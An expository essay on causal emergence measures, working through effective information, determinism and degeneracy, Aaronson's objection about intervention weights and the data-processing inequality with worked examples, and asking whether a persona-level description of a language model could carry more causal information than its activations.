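# Causal emergence measures and levels of description in neural networks

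## What does it mean to describe a neural network at different levels?

Causal emergence is the idea that a coarse description of a system can capture its causes and effects better than a detailed one. The name covers a small family of measures from information theory. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues published the first in 2013, using small networks of logic gates, and Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a rather different one in 2020. To illustrate the idea, suppose someone knew the state of every air particle in a room. They could in principle predict that the thermostat would read 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but, as Hoel (2025) points out in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the exact arrangement of particles was not, because a great many other arrangements would have led to it.

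We can also describe a large language model at different levels. An engineer can describe it as billions of numbers, and a user can describe it as a patient, slightly formal assistant. Whether the user's description could carry more causal information depends on which numbers the engineer means and how we compare causal information.

### The levels of one language model

Llama 3 70B, for example, is an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, which are numbers set during training. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through 80 layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The two main parts of a layer are a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on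 the current token alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Even the amount of information passed between tokens is large. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count the links through which attention brings information from earlier tokens to the 101st token of a text. With 8 heads in each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions, there are 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

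The persona is another kind of description. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author and the user-facing assistant to one of the author's characters, and strictly distinguishes the character from the network. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona slightly more narrowly, as a stable profile of dispositions that an observer can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. To measure anything, a researcher needs a persona variable, which is a number or label computed from the model's internal state or output that indicates which character or trait the model is enacting.

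During a conversation, the text grows and the activations change with every token. The persona can change too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked one candidate persona variable in Llama 3.3 70B and found that it drifted away from the default assistant as a simulated user in distress kept talking. The weights normally stay fixed, so they are best thought of as the rule by which the system moves from state to state, and the text and activations as the state it is in. There are exceptions in research systems. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) departs from this "train then deploy" arrangement with a method that updates one matrix in the feed-forward blocks while the model is in use. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes several other systems that update their parameters with information from use.

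Randomness enters mainly when a token is sampled from the probabilities the network outputs. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the same question may still get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mostly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. These differences start out tiny, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models they can lead to different chains of thought. Given exactly the same batch of requests, a pass through the network gives the same result. The near absence of noise within a single pass matters because some measures give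 a coarse description a higher score for averaging out noise.

### Coarse-graining and supervenience

A system with two units, A and B, each either 0 or 1, can be in four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If this is the finest description an analyst uses, each state is a microstate, and the four together are the microscale. If the analyst records only whether the units match, 00 and 11 become "same", and 01 and 10 become "different". A rule that groups microstates in this way is a coarse-graining. The two groups are macrostates, and the description that uses them is a macroscale.

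The states can be grouped in other ways. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) gives 15 possible partitions for four states, including the trivial one that leaves every state on its own, and 4,140 for eight states.

The macroscale here supervenes on the microscale, which means that fixing the microstate fixes the macrostate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the relation with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the molecules, but it may sell for a different price. Similarly, a persona variable computed from activations cannot differ between two runs with identical activations. A user's impression of the model's character can differ, as the price can, because it also depends on the user.

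Supervenience often runs only one way. For example, knowing that a pair is in the state "same" is not enough to tell whether it is 00 or 11. Levels are harder to order in a language model because, with the weights held fixed, the text so far determines the activations, apart from rounding. Operators rely on this when they move a conversation to another server. Beckmann and Butlin note that the standard practice is to rebuild the stored activations by running the transcript through the model again. An analyst could reasonably take the text, the activations, or the outputs of whole attention heads as the microscale, since nothing in the network determines which to use.

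### Causes in bits

To say anything about causes the analyst needs to know how states lead to one another. Let the two units follow a rule adapted from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. At each step the pair keeps its macrostate with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, and in either case it lands at random on one of the two microstates in the group. A transition matrix lists the chances, with a row for each current state:

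| Current state | Next state: same | Next state: different |
|---|---|---|
| same | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| different | 0.1 | 0.9 |

There are two ways to fill in such a table, and they can give different results. One is to watch the system and count what follows each state. The other is to put the system into a state and see what follows, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(x). Suppose an operator instructs a chatbot to be sarcastic, and its first and tenth replies are both sarcastic. Someone watching many chatbots could predict whether the tenth reply would be sarcastic from the first, even if the first had no influence on it, because the instruction would explain both. Replacing the first reply with a sincere one and letting the conversation continue would show how much influence it had.

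An experimenter can only put the pair into the macrostate "same" by putting it into 00 or 11, so setting a macrostate also requires deciding how to choose between its microstates. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) treats a macro intervention as an equally weighted average over the microstates in the group.

The unit of measurement is the bit. Entropy measures uncertainty: for each possible outcome, multiply its probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*), then add up. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The next macrostate of a pair now in "same" is much less uncertain:

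0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose the experimenter sets the pair to "same" half the time and to "different" half the time. An observer who doesn't know the setting has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next macrostate, because the two possibilities are equally likely. Learning the setting reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information between the setting and the next macrostate is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

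That figure depends on the experimenter choosing each setting half the time. If the experimenter had chosen "same" every time, the mutual information would have been zero because the setting would not have varied, even though the transition matrix would have been unchanged. The weights given to the different settings are called the intervention distribution. Hoel's effective information, the basis of the first version of the theory, gives every state equal weight.

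### Three meanings of "more causal information"

Rosas and colleagues define supervenience statistically, so that a supervenient feature gives no further help in predicting the future once the complete current microstate is known. Someone who says that the persona level carries more causal information than the activations must therefore be claiming something other than better prediction from a complete record. The claim could mean at least three things, which the two-unit system distinguishes. All the figures below assume that every state in the row's description is equally likely at the start.

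| Description | Size of state | Information about the next state | Information per bit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units (microscale) | 2 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.266 |
| Same or different (macroscale) | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.531 |
| Unit A alone, or B alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The strongest claim is that the macroscale carries more bits than the full microstate. Here the two are equal. *Emergence as the conversion of information* presents the usual reductionist view as a null hypothesis: a macroscale can at best match the microscale, because it only compresses what the microscale already contains. In Hoel's first theory, a macroscale can carry more, and effective information is meant to show this. For a persona, the claim would be that an experimenter learns more about what the model does next by setting the character than by setting all the model's activations, when the interventions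 at each level are spread evenly over that level's possible states.

A more modest claim is that the higher-level description has more causal strength relative to its size. Size is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so the four microstates take 2 bits and the two macrostates take 1. Per bit of size, "same or different" scores twice as high as the full description. Hoel's 2025 version of the theory uses a score of this kind by dropping the size term from the calculation. A persona variable could score well by this standard while carrying far fewer bits in total than the activations. This claim seems to me easier to satisfy, because the full state of a language model is so large.

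The remaining claim is about how information is distributed among the parts. Neither unit A nor unit B alone provides any information about what comes next, but together they provide 0.531 bits. Information that parts carry only jointly is called synergy, and Rosas and colleagues designed their measures to detect it. A persona would qualify as emergent under these measures if its state helped predict the model's future in a way that no single part, such as an attention head, could. Researchers can also apply the measures to recordings of a system that nobody has intervened on. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that causation then means predictive ability, which is a weaker standard than causation defined with Pearl's operator.

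One claim about a macroscale can hold when another fails. Suppose the rule is changed so that A always keeps its value and B is set by a coin toss, and the macroscale is A's value. The macroscale carries 1 bit for 1 bit of size, while the microscale carries 1 bit for 2 bits of size, so the macroscale is stronger for its size. But it doesn't describe a joint property, because A is a single part.

Whether information counts as joint also depends on what counts as a part, as Rosas and colleagues stress. Under the original rule, if the analyst records A and whether B matches A, instead of A and B, the four microstates are the same. But the match is now a part, and it predicts the future by itself, so the synergy disappears. Analysts of a language model make the same sort of choice when they treat single activations, attention heads or layers as the parts.

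### Emergent abilities are something else

In writing about language models, "emergence" more often refers to skills that appear as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised this use in 2022, defining emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats the well-known example of three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. A follow-up study found that some of them become smooth improvements under a more continuous measure of success, but other researchers doubt that this holds generally.

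Either way, the comparison is between different models, whereas causal emergence compares two descriptions of the same model. A network can therefore have or lack causal emergence without ever growing. A jump in arithmetic performance isn't evidence that any macroscale of the larger network carries more causal information, in any of the three senses. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where success at a task comes with new coarse-grained representations inside the network, and a benchmark score can't establish whether those exist.

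## How can a coarser description have more effective information than a finer one?

In the first version of Hoel's theory, a macroscale can have more effective information than the full microscale because each description is tested in a separate experiment, which gives equal weight to every state in that description. Grouping microstates therefore changes the experiment as well as the description.

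Effective information (EI) is older than the theory of causal emergence. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi used it to measure the influence of one part of a system on another. He replaces the first part's outputs with random noise, so that every pattern is equally likely, and measures how much the second part's responses depend on that noise. In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi applied EI to a whole system acting on itself from one time step to the next, and compared the results at different scales.

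### How to calculate effective information

For a system with *n* states, the experimenter puts the system into each state equally often and records the chances of each next state. These chances are the rows of the transition matrix. The average of the rows is the effect distribution, which is what an observer should expect to see next without knowing which state the experimenter chose. A state makes a difference to the future to the extent that its own row departs from this average. If *p* is the probability of some next state in the row and *q* is its probability in the effect distribution, the size of the departure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

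the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) over all the next states.

EI is the average of this divergence over the *n* starting states. It equals the mutual information between the interventions and their effects, so the EI in the "same or different" example was 0.531 bits.

Hoel likens the equal weights to a randomised trial, and points out that how often people use a light switch doesn't affect its causal connection to the bulb. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give the related reason that equal weights make EI depend only on the transition matrix, so it can be calculated from a known matrix without experimenting on the system.

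Hoel illustrates the measure with three chains of four states each. In one, each state leads with certainty to a different next state. The effect distribution is then 1/4 for each state, so every row diverges from it by log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits, and EI is 2 bits. Another chain is completely random, with every state leading to each of the four states with probability 1/4. Every row is identical to the average, so the current state makes no difference to the next one and EI is 0.

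The remaining chain lies between these extremes. States 1 and 2 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, while states 3 and 4 both lead to state 4 with certainty. The average of the four rows is 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. For state 1 or 2 the divergence is

3 × 1/3 × log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/6) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit,

and for state 3 or 4 it is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. All four states have a divergence of 1 bit, so EI is 1 bit.

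### Determinism, degeneracy and size

This chain falls short of 2 bits for two reasons. Some of its states have unpredictable effects, and some share their effects with other states. To separate the two, write log₂(*p*/*q*) as log₂(1/*q*) − log₂(1/*p*). Averaged over all the rows, the part with 1/*p* is the average entropy of a row. In the part with 1/*q*, averaging the rows turns each *p* into *q*, which leaves the entropy of the effect distribution. So

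EI = entropy of the effect distribution − average entropy of a row.

Both entropies lie between 0 and log₂ *n*. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, use them to define two scores between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of a row ÷ log₂ *n*)

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the effect distribution ÷ log₂ *n*)

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the 1s and leaves EI ÷ log₂ *n*. Hence

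EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*.

Here are the values for Hoel's chains, along with a case that Yuan and colleagues also discuss, in which every state leads to the same next state:

| Four-state chain | Average row entropy | Entropy of effects | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state has its own successor | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Partly random, partly converging | 0.792 | 1.792 | 0.604 | 0.104 | 1 bit |
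| Completely random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| All states lead to one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row is perfectly predictable, but its EI is zero because intervening on the state doesn't change what follows. This is called degeneracy.

Hoel's first theory calls determinism minus degeneracy the "effectiveness" of a system, and the second theory uses the same difference as its CP score. EI also depends on the number of states. A switch that perfectly controls a bulb and a dial with 256 settings that perfectly controls 256 levels of brightness each have an effectiveness of 1. But the switch has 1 bit of EI and the dial has 8, which Hoel regards as a real causal difference.

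Coarse-graining always reduces size, so a macroscale can have more EI than its microscale only if the rise in effectiveness more than makes up for that reduction.

### Seven scattered states and a steady one

Hoel's simplest example of a gain in effective information is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. The eighth state always leads back to itself.

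At the microscale, the effect distribution is even. Each of the first seven states receives 1/7 from seven of the eight rows, which averages to 1/8, and the eighth receives 1 from a single row, which also averages to 1/8. The divergences are therefore:

- for each of the seven scattered states, log₂(1/7 ÷ 1/8) = log₂(8/7) = 0.193 bits
- for the eighth state, log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits

EI is (7 × 0.193 + 3) ÷ 8 = 0.544 bits, which Hoel gives as 0.55. Determinism is 0.181, degeneracy is 0 and size is 3 bits, so (0.181 − 0) × 3 gives the same value apart from rounding. Setting the system to the eighth state yields 3 bits, but that state gets only an eighth of the weight. An experimenter who sets one of the other seven learns little more than that the system will not be in the eighth state next.

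Now group the seven states into one macrostate. The group always leads to itself, and so does the eighth state:

| Current state | Next state: group of seven | Next state: eighth |
|---|---|---|
| group of seven | 1 | 0 |
| eighth | 0 | 1 |

The rows have no entropy, and the effect distribution is split evenly between two states, so its entropy is 1 bit. EI is therefore 1 bit, 0.456 bits more than at the microscale. Size fell from 3 bits to 1, so effectiveness had to more than triple for EI to rise. It increased by a factor of about 5.5, from 0.181 to 1.

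Hoel shows that the ratio of macroscale to microscale EI can be arbitrarily large. With 1,000 states, of which 999 move at random among themselves, the microscale EI is about 0.011 bits, while the two-state description still has 1 bit. The 999 states don't need to be interchangeable either. In another version of the eight-state example, Hoel gives each of the seven states its own pattern of transitions. This makes them slightly easier to tell apart by their effects and raises the microscale EI to 0.81 bits. The macroscale EI stays at 1 bit because none of the seven ever leads to the eighth.

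### What it means to set a macrostate

Setting the system to "the group of seven" means averaging evenly over interventions on its seven members. In Hoel's notation, for a macrostate *M* that contains *k* microstates,

do(*M*) = 1/*k* × the sum of do(*s*) over the microstates *s* in *M*.

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) describes this weighting in two steps. Every macrostate gets equal weight, which is then divided equally among its microstates. In the seven-plus-one chain, the group of seven gets a weight of 1/2, so each of its members gets 1/14, and the eighth state gets the other 1/2. In the microscale experiment, each of the eight states had a weight of 1/8. The steady, informative state therefore comes up four times as often as before, and each uninformative one comes up a little over half as often.

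The same paper considers grouping the causes while leaving the effects ungrouped. This again gives 1 bit in this chain, so the gain doesn't depend on ignoring which of the seven states comes next.

Hoel acknowledges this, writing that macro interventions "warp" the distribution over microstates. The weights are still even at the macroscale. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the macro weights should be inherited from the micro ones. Averaging is also harder to justify when the grouped states behave differently, as in the messier chain, because a single macro intervention then represents several micro interventions with different effects.

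### Gains from noise and gains from convergence

The seven-plus-one chain has no degeneracy at the microscale, so its whole gain comes from removing noise. Yuan and colleagues describe a more realistic example from the 2013 paper, with four units that can each be on or off. A and B take their inputs from C and D, and vice versa. Each unit is an unreliable AND gate, which is supposed to come on only if both its inputs were on. The 16 microstates have 1.15 bits of EI out of a possible 4.

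The analyst then groups A and B into one macro unit, which counts as on only when both are on, and does the same with C and D. This leaves four macrostates, with 1.55 bits of effective information out of a possible 2. The published figures are consistent with gates that turn on by mistake 30% of the time. A macro unit turns on by mistake only if both of its gates do so at once, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so grouping makes the system more reliable.

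Not every grouping raises EI. Yuan and colleagues show that assigning the same pairs to "on" and "off" in another way lowers EI to 0.18 bits. Under the theory, the analyst therefore has to search the possible groupings for the one with the highest EI. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later researchers also require the macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy.

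A system without noise can also show a gain if different states lead to the same next state. In the 2016 preprint of *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel arranges six noiseless AND gates in a cycle of three pairs. Both gates in a pair take their inputs from the two gates in the previous pair, so after one step each pair is either 11 or 00, whatever state the network started in.

Because every row of the matrix has zero entropy, EI is simply the entropy of the effect distribution. With all 64 microstates equally likely, the two gates of any given pair are both on a quarter of the time. The next pair is therefore 11 with probability 1/4 and 00 with probability 3/4, which has an entropy of

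1/4 × log₂ 4 + 3/4 × log₂(4/3) = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 bits.

The three pairs vary independently in the microscale experiment, so EI is 3 × 0.811 = 2.43 bits. The network's size is 6 bits, so its effectiveness is 0.41. Determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.59.

At the macroscale, a pair is on if it is 11 and off if it is 00, 01 or 10. Each pair then copies the state of the pair before it. Each of the eight macrostates leads to a unique macrostate, so determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0, and EI is 3 bits, which is 0.57 bits more than at the microscale.

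| System | Description | Size | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-plus-one chain | 8 microstates | 3 bits | 0.181 | 0 | 0.544 bits |
| | 2 macrostates | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Four unreliable AND gates | 16 microstates | 4 bits | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.15 bits |
| | 4 macrostates | 2 bits | 0.78 | 0.006 | 1.55 bits |
| Six reliable AND gates | 64 microstates | 6 bits | 1 | 0.59 | 2.43 bits |
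| | 8 macrostates | 3 bits | 1 | 0 | 3 bits |

The six reliable gates are the most relevant example for neural networks, because a single pass through a trained network has hardly any noise to average out. A coarser description could still gain effective information from convergence, where different states lead to the same next state. For instance, many different sets of activations can lead to the same most likely token, just as 00, 01 and 10 all lead to 00 in the next pair of gates.

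However, convergence has to be strong to make up for the loss of size. Comolatti and Hoel write that in many systems without uncertainty at the microscale, the macroscale has less causal strength. In an example from the 2013 paper, a designer uses nine simpler gates to build an exclusive-or gate, which comes on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The nine gates are deterministic and converge only slightly, with a degeneracy of 0.17. The nine-gate description has 7.43 bits of EI, while the description of the circuit as an exclusive-or gate has 2 bits. Someone who wants to know what the circuit is for would surely prefer the second description, which suggests that a description with more EI can be less useful to a human reader.

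If every state in a system has its own successor, the system already has the maximum EI for its size, and any grouping must lower it. Hoel discusses a possible objection from physics that if the most basic laws were all one-to-one in this way, a coarser description of a complete and isolated physical system could never have more EI. Hoel replies that whether physics is like this is an open question, and that any system open to its surroundings receives noise from outside. A language model seems to be similarly open, because users' messages and randomly sampled tokens keep entering the network from outside.

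An analyst can also group time steps. The 2013 paper gives an example of two units that respond to a two-spike burst with a two-spike burst of their own. Over a single time step, EI is 0.16 bits, because one spike is weak evidence of whether a burst is under way. Over two steps it is 1.38 bits, and it rises to 2 bits when the analyst also groups each unit's two-step record into "burst" or "no burst". Any persona description of a language model would probably need this kind of grouping, because a character becomes apparent over many tokens.

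### Macroscales as codes

Hoel argued in 2017 that these gains are less strange than they appear, because communication engineers have known something similar since the 1940s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a noisy channel with a table in which each row gives the probabilities of every output for one input. The table has the same form as a transition matrix. The mutual information between input and output depends on the table and on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can reach by adjusting those frequencies.

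Hoel compares a causal system to a communication channel, with interventions as the inputs, effects as the outputs, and a macroscale as a code. Take a chain of four states in which each of the first three moves to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always returns to itself. A sender who uses all four states as separate symbols tries to send 2 bits at each step, but noise destroys 1.19 of them on average, which leaves 0.81. If the sender instead treats the first three states as a single symbol, "0", and the fourth as "1", each step carries 1 bit without error. The first code sends a message of 12 binary digits in 6 steps, probably with many errors, while the second takes 12 steps and makes none. The capacity of this channel is also 1 bit per step.

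The comparison helps explain the gain, but it also narrows the claim. The microscale table determines the capacity, which the sender reaches by choosing suitable weights for the microstates. A macroscale can carry more information than the microscale does when all microstates have equal weight, but it cannot exceed that capacity.

It also explains when no gain is possible. In some channels, every row contains the same probabilities in a different order, and every column has the same total. Equal weights are then already the best choice, so coarse-graining can't improve on them. The two-unit system with "same" and "different" states is one example, and its macroscale only matched the microscale, at 0.531 bits. Hoel concludes that causal emergence requires some asymmetry among a system's states.

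Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any of its possible descriptions can reach. It can't exceed Shannon's capacity, but it comes closer as the analyst allows more kinds of description. Besides grouping states, the analyst can hold some units fixed, let others vary unobserved in the background, or leave out certain states. In one example with eight states, six lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two each lead back to themselves. Leaving out the six random states raises EI from 0.63 bits to 1 bit. Hoel counts the result as a macroscale because it has fewer states, but it seems a weaker example than the AND gates, since the gain comes from leaving out most of the system's states.

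### The ceiling on a macroscale

The number of states in any macroscale limits its EI. EI is a mutual information, so it can't exceed the uncertainty about which intervention the experimenter chose, which is log₂ *m* bits for *m* equally weighted macrostates. The two-state description of the seven-plus-one chain reaches its limit of 1 bit, and the eight-state description of the AND gates reaches its limit of 3 bits. The gain in EI over the microscale can't exceed log₂ *m* either, because the microscale's EI is never negative.

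A persona variable with 100 possible values can have at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of EI, and it reaches that limit only if each value always leads to a next value that no other value leads to. If the model's microscale has more than 6.64 bits of EI, no variable with 100 values can show a gain over it, however reliable the persona is.

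## Is the gain an artefact of how interventions are weighted?

In the first version of Hoel's theory, the gain is an artefact of the weighting. The seven-plus-one chain and both networks of AND gates gain effective information only because the macroscale experiment weights interventions differently from the microscale one, and the gains disappear when the weights match. Hoel argues that the weights should differ, and has since published a version of the theory whose score can rise even when they match. In that case, the rise comes from the smaller size of the coarser description.

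### Aaronson's example

Aaronson raised the objection in a blog post in June 2017, using a noiseless variant of the seven-plus-one chain. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads back to itself. If an experimenter sets each of the eight states equally often, the next state is state 1 seven times out of eight. The starting state settles the next state completely, so the information it carries is just the entropy of the effects:

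7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.169 + 0.375 = 0.544 bits.

Hoel's original chain gives the same figure, because in both chains the current state reveals only which of the two groups comes next.

At the macroscale, states 1 to 7 are grouped as "A" and state 8 is "B". A always leads to A, and B to B. Effective information gives A and B a weight of 1/2 each, which yields 1 bit. But setting the eight microstates equally often sets A 7/8 of the time and B 1/8 of the time. With these inherited weights, the macroscale calculation is the same sum as before and gives 0.544 bits. Aaronson concludes that the whole argument amounts to "a normalization issue".

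The weights can also be matched in the other direction. If the microscale experiment gives state 8 a weight of 1/2 and the other seven states 1/14 each, the microscale also carries 1 bit.

| Weight on states 1 to 7 together | Weight on state 8 | Microscale information | Macroscale information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.544 bits | 0.544 bits |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's comparison uses the microscale figure from the top row and the macroscale figure from the bottom row, but there is no gain within either row.

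The AND gates behave in the same way. A pair of gates counts as "on" in only one of its four microstates, so it inherits a weight of 1/4 for "on" and 3/4 for "off", where effective information gives each 1/2. Recalculating the macroscale with inherited weights gives:

| System | Microscale EI | Macroscale EI | Macroscale information with inherited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-plus-one chain | 0.544 bits | 1 bit | 0.544 bits |
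| Four unreliable AND gates | 1.15 bits | 1.55 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Six reliable AND gates | 2.43 bits | 3 bits | 2.43 bits |

The six reliable gates are the closest parallel to a trained network, and their gain from convergence depends on how interventions are weighted just as much as a gain from noise does.

Aaronson accepts that there are higher-level causes. He writes that he scratched his nose because it itched, and a physicist who believes that particles determine everything can agree. But he rejects the idea that such causes pose any difficulty for reductionism, or that a macroscale could hold information missing from the microstates beneath it.

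### The data-processing inequality

A general theorem lies behind these examples. Let *X* be the microstate, *Z* the macrostate computed from it, and *Y* whatever an observer wants to predict. Write I(*X*;*Y*) for the mutual information between *X* and *Y*. Because the microstate fixes the macrostate, telling someone the microstate amounts to telling them the macrostate and then filling in the details. So the information splits into two parts:

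I(*X*;*Y*) = I(*Z*;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Y* | *Z*).

The last term is the extra information that the details provide to someone who already knows the macrostate. Like any mutual information it can be zero but never negative, so

I(*Z*;*Y*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*).

This is the data-processing inequality. It says that computing something from a variable can't add information about a target.

Effective information at the macroscale usually involves a coarser target too, since the observer predicts the next macrostate, *W*, which is itself computed from the next microstate, *Y*. The same argument applied to the target shows that this can only lower the figure further:

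I(*Z*;*W*) ≤ I(*Z*;*Y*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*).

The proof assumes that the weight on each macrostate is the sum of the weights on its microstates. Effective information weights all states equally at each level, so it violates this assumption whenever macrostates contain different numbers of microstates.

The two levels tie exactly in all three systems in the table because the details are irrelevant there. When the details matter, the macroscale scores lower than the microscale under inherited weights. In Hoel's messier version of the seven-plus-one chain, where the seven states behave differently, the theory's own weighting gives a gain from 0.81 bits at the microscale to 1 bit at the macroscale. With inherited weights, the macroscale has 0.544 bits, a loss of about 0.27. Whether this system counts as a case of emergence therefore depends on the choice of weights.

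When commenters on the blog post raised the inequality, Hoel replied that it conflicts with causal emergence no more than it conflicts with Shannon's work on noisy channels. The inequality rules out extracting extra information from a message after it has arrived, but on Hoel's account, using a macroscale changes what the experimenter sends. Aaronson answered that the theorem assumes macroscale weights are inherited from the microscale, an assumption Hoel rejects. Their disagreement is therefore about whether a comparison between levels has to use matching weights, not about the mathematics.

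### Hoel's case for separate weights

Hoel argues in *a primer on causal emergence* that interventions at a level should be weighted at that level. Someone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb tries "up" and "down" equally often. Under Aaronson's rule, they would first have to count the atomic arrangements corresponding to each position and weight the positions accordingly. Hoel objects that the strength of the connection would then depend on facts unrelated to switches or bulbs.

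The chain with 1,000 states shows how large this effect can be. Its macroscale is a perfect two-state mechanism, in which each group always leads to itself. If one group contains 999 of the microstates, the inherited weights are 0.999 and 0.001, and the score is about 0.011 bits. If each group contained 500, the score would be 1 bit. The two-state transition matrix is identical in both cases, so a measure of the macroscale mechanism alone should give both the same score.

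This is a good argument against always inheriting weights from equally likely microstates, but a weaker one against matching. An experimenter can start from the macroscale, give "up" and "down" half the weight each, and spread each half over its microstates without knowing how many there are. The microscale then carries at least as much information as the macroscale. Hoel replies that this treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale, because the groups now determine how often each microstate comes up. That is true, but a microscale description can be tested with any weights, and the system's transition matrix gives no reason to prefer equal ones.

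Hoel also considers a system with four elements, A, B, C and D, and a macroscale that leaves out D. He argues that if both levels must use the same interventions, the experimenter has to leave D out of the microscale too, and ends up comparing a description with itself. But the experimenter can also match the interventions by varying all four elements in a single experiment and recording only A, B and C for the macroscale. This keeps the two descriptions distinct, and the data-processing inequality still applies.

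Aaronson quotes a different defence from Hoel's paper on channel capacity. Nature may act on some systems with weights that suit a particular macroscale. Aaronson replies that unknown influences could produce many other weights. This seems right in general, but which weights a particular system receives is an empirical question. If a machine receives "up" and "down" equally often, 1 bit is the correct figure for its use at both scales, because the microstates occur with the frequencies those inputs produce.

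In the published peer reviews of Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022), a philosophical critique of the theory, one reviewer agreed that the macroscale scores higher only because weighting interventions equally at one level is incompatible with weighting them equally at the other. The reviewer saw nothing wrong with using equal weights at each level, but thought this limited the theory to questions about how a mechanism works rather than what a system does in operation. The difference could be large for a deployed language model, whose inputs come from users.

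In the primer, Hoel says a stronger criticism than Aaronson's is that nobody has proved effective information to be the best or only measure of causation. There could be better measures that show no emergence. Hoel's later work with Renzo Comolatti addresses this problem.

### A dozen measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They applied them to a model with 16 microstates in two groups of eight, which always crosses from one group to the other. The macroscale is therefore perfectly reliable, however noisy the microscale is. The researchers varied the noise and the convergence, and tried three kinds of weights:

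- equal weights on all states
- observed weights, meaning the long-run frequency of each state
- local weights, which cover only states similar to the current one

Comolatti and Hoel found cases of causal emergence with every measure. The only combination of measure and weights that showed none was average effective information with observed weights, which is ordinary mutual information. They grant Aaronson's point in this case.

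One of the simpler measures comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. It is the probability of an effect given its cause, minus the probability of that effect given any other state. Take the noisiest version of the model, where each state leads to each of the eight states on the other side with probability 1/8. For a single microstate and a single effect, the 15 alternatives include seven from the same group, which could also have produced the effect, and eight that couldn't. The score is

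1/8 − (7/15 × 1/8) = 0.067.

At the macroscale, each group always leads to the other and nothing else does, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

In this example, equal weights on the 16 microstates give each group a weight of 1/2, so the weights match, and effective information is 1 bit at both levels. The weights therefore don't explain why Eells's score rises from 0.067 to 1. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this rise, because Eells's score isn't a mutual information.

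Changing the effect first and then the cause shows where the rise comes from. If the cause is still a single microstate but the effect is now "the system is in the other group", the score rises to 1 − 7/15 = 0.533, because the effect covers eight states instead of one. Replacing the single microstate with its whole group then raises the score to 1. As in the thermostat argument, the single microstate scores lower because seven others would have had the same effect, so it was not necessary.

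These results answer the charge that causal emergence depends entirely on mismatched weights, but the number of measures makes the evidence look broader than it is. Comolatti and Hoel stress that many of the measures are the same formula rediscovered. For example, three measures proposed by Judea Pearl reduce under certain conditions to those of Eells, the philosopher David Lewis and the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Nearly all the measures combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how few other causes would do so. A macroscale that improves both will raise most of the measures together, so their agreement doesn't amount to a dozen independent confirmations.

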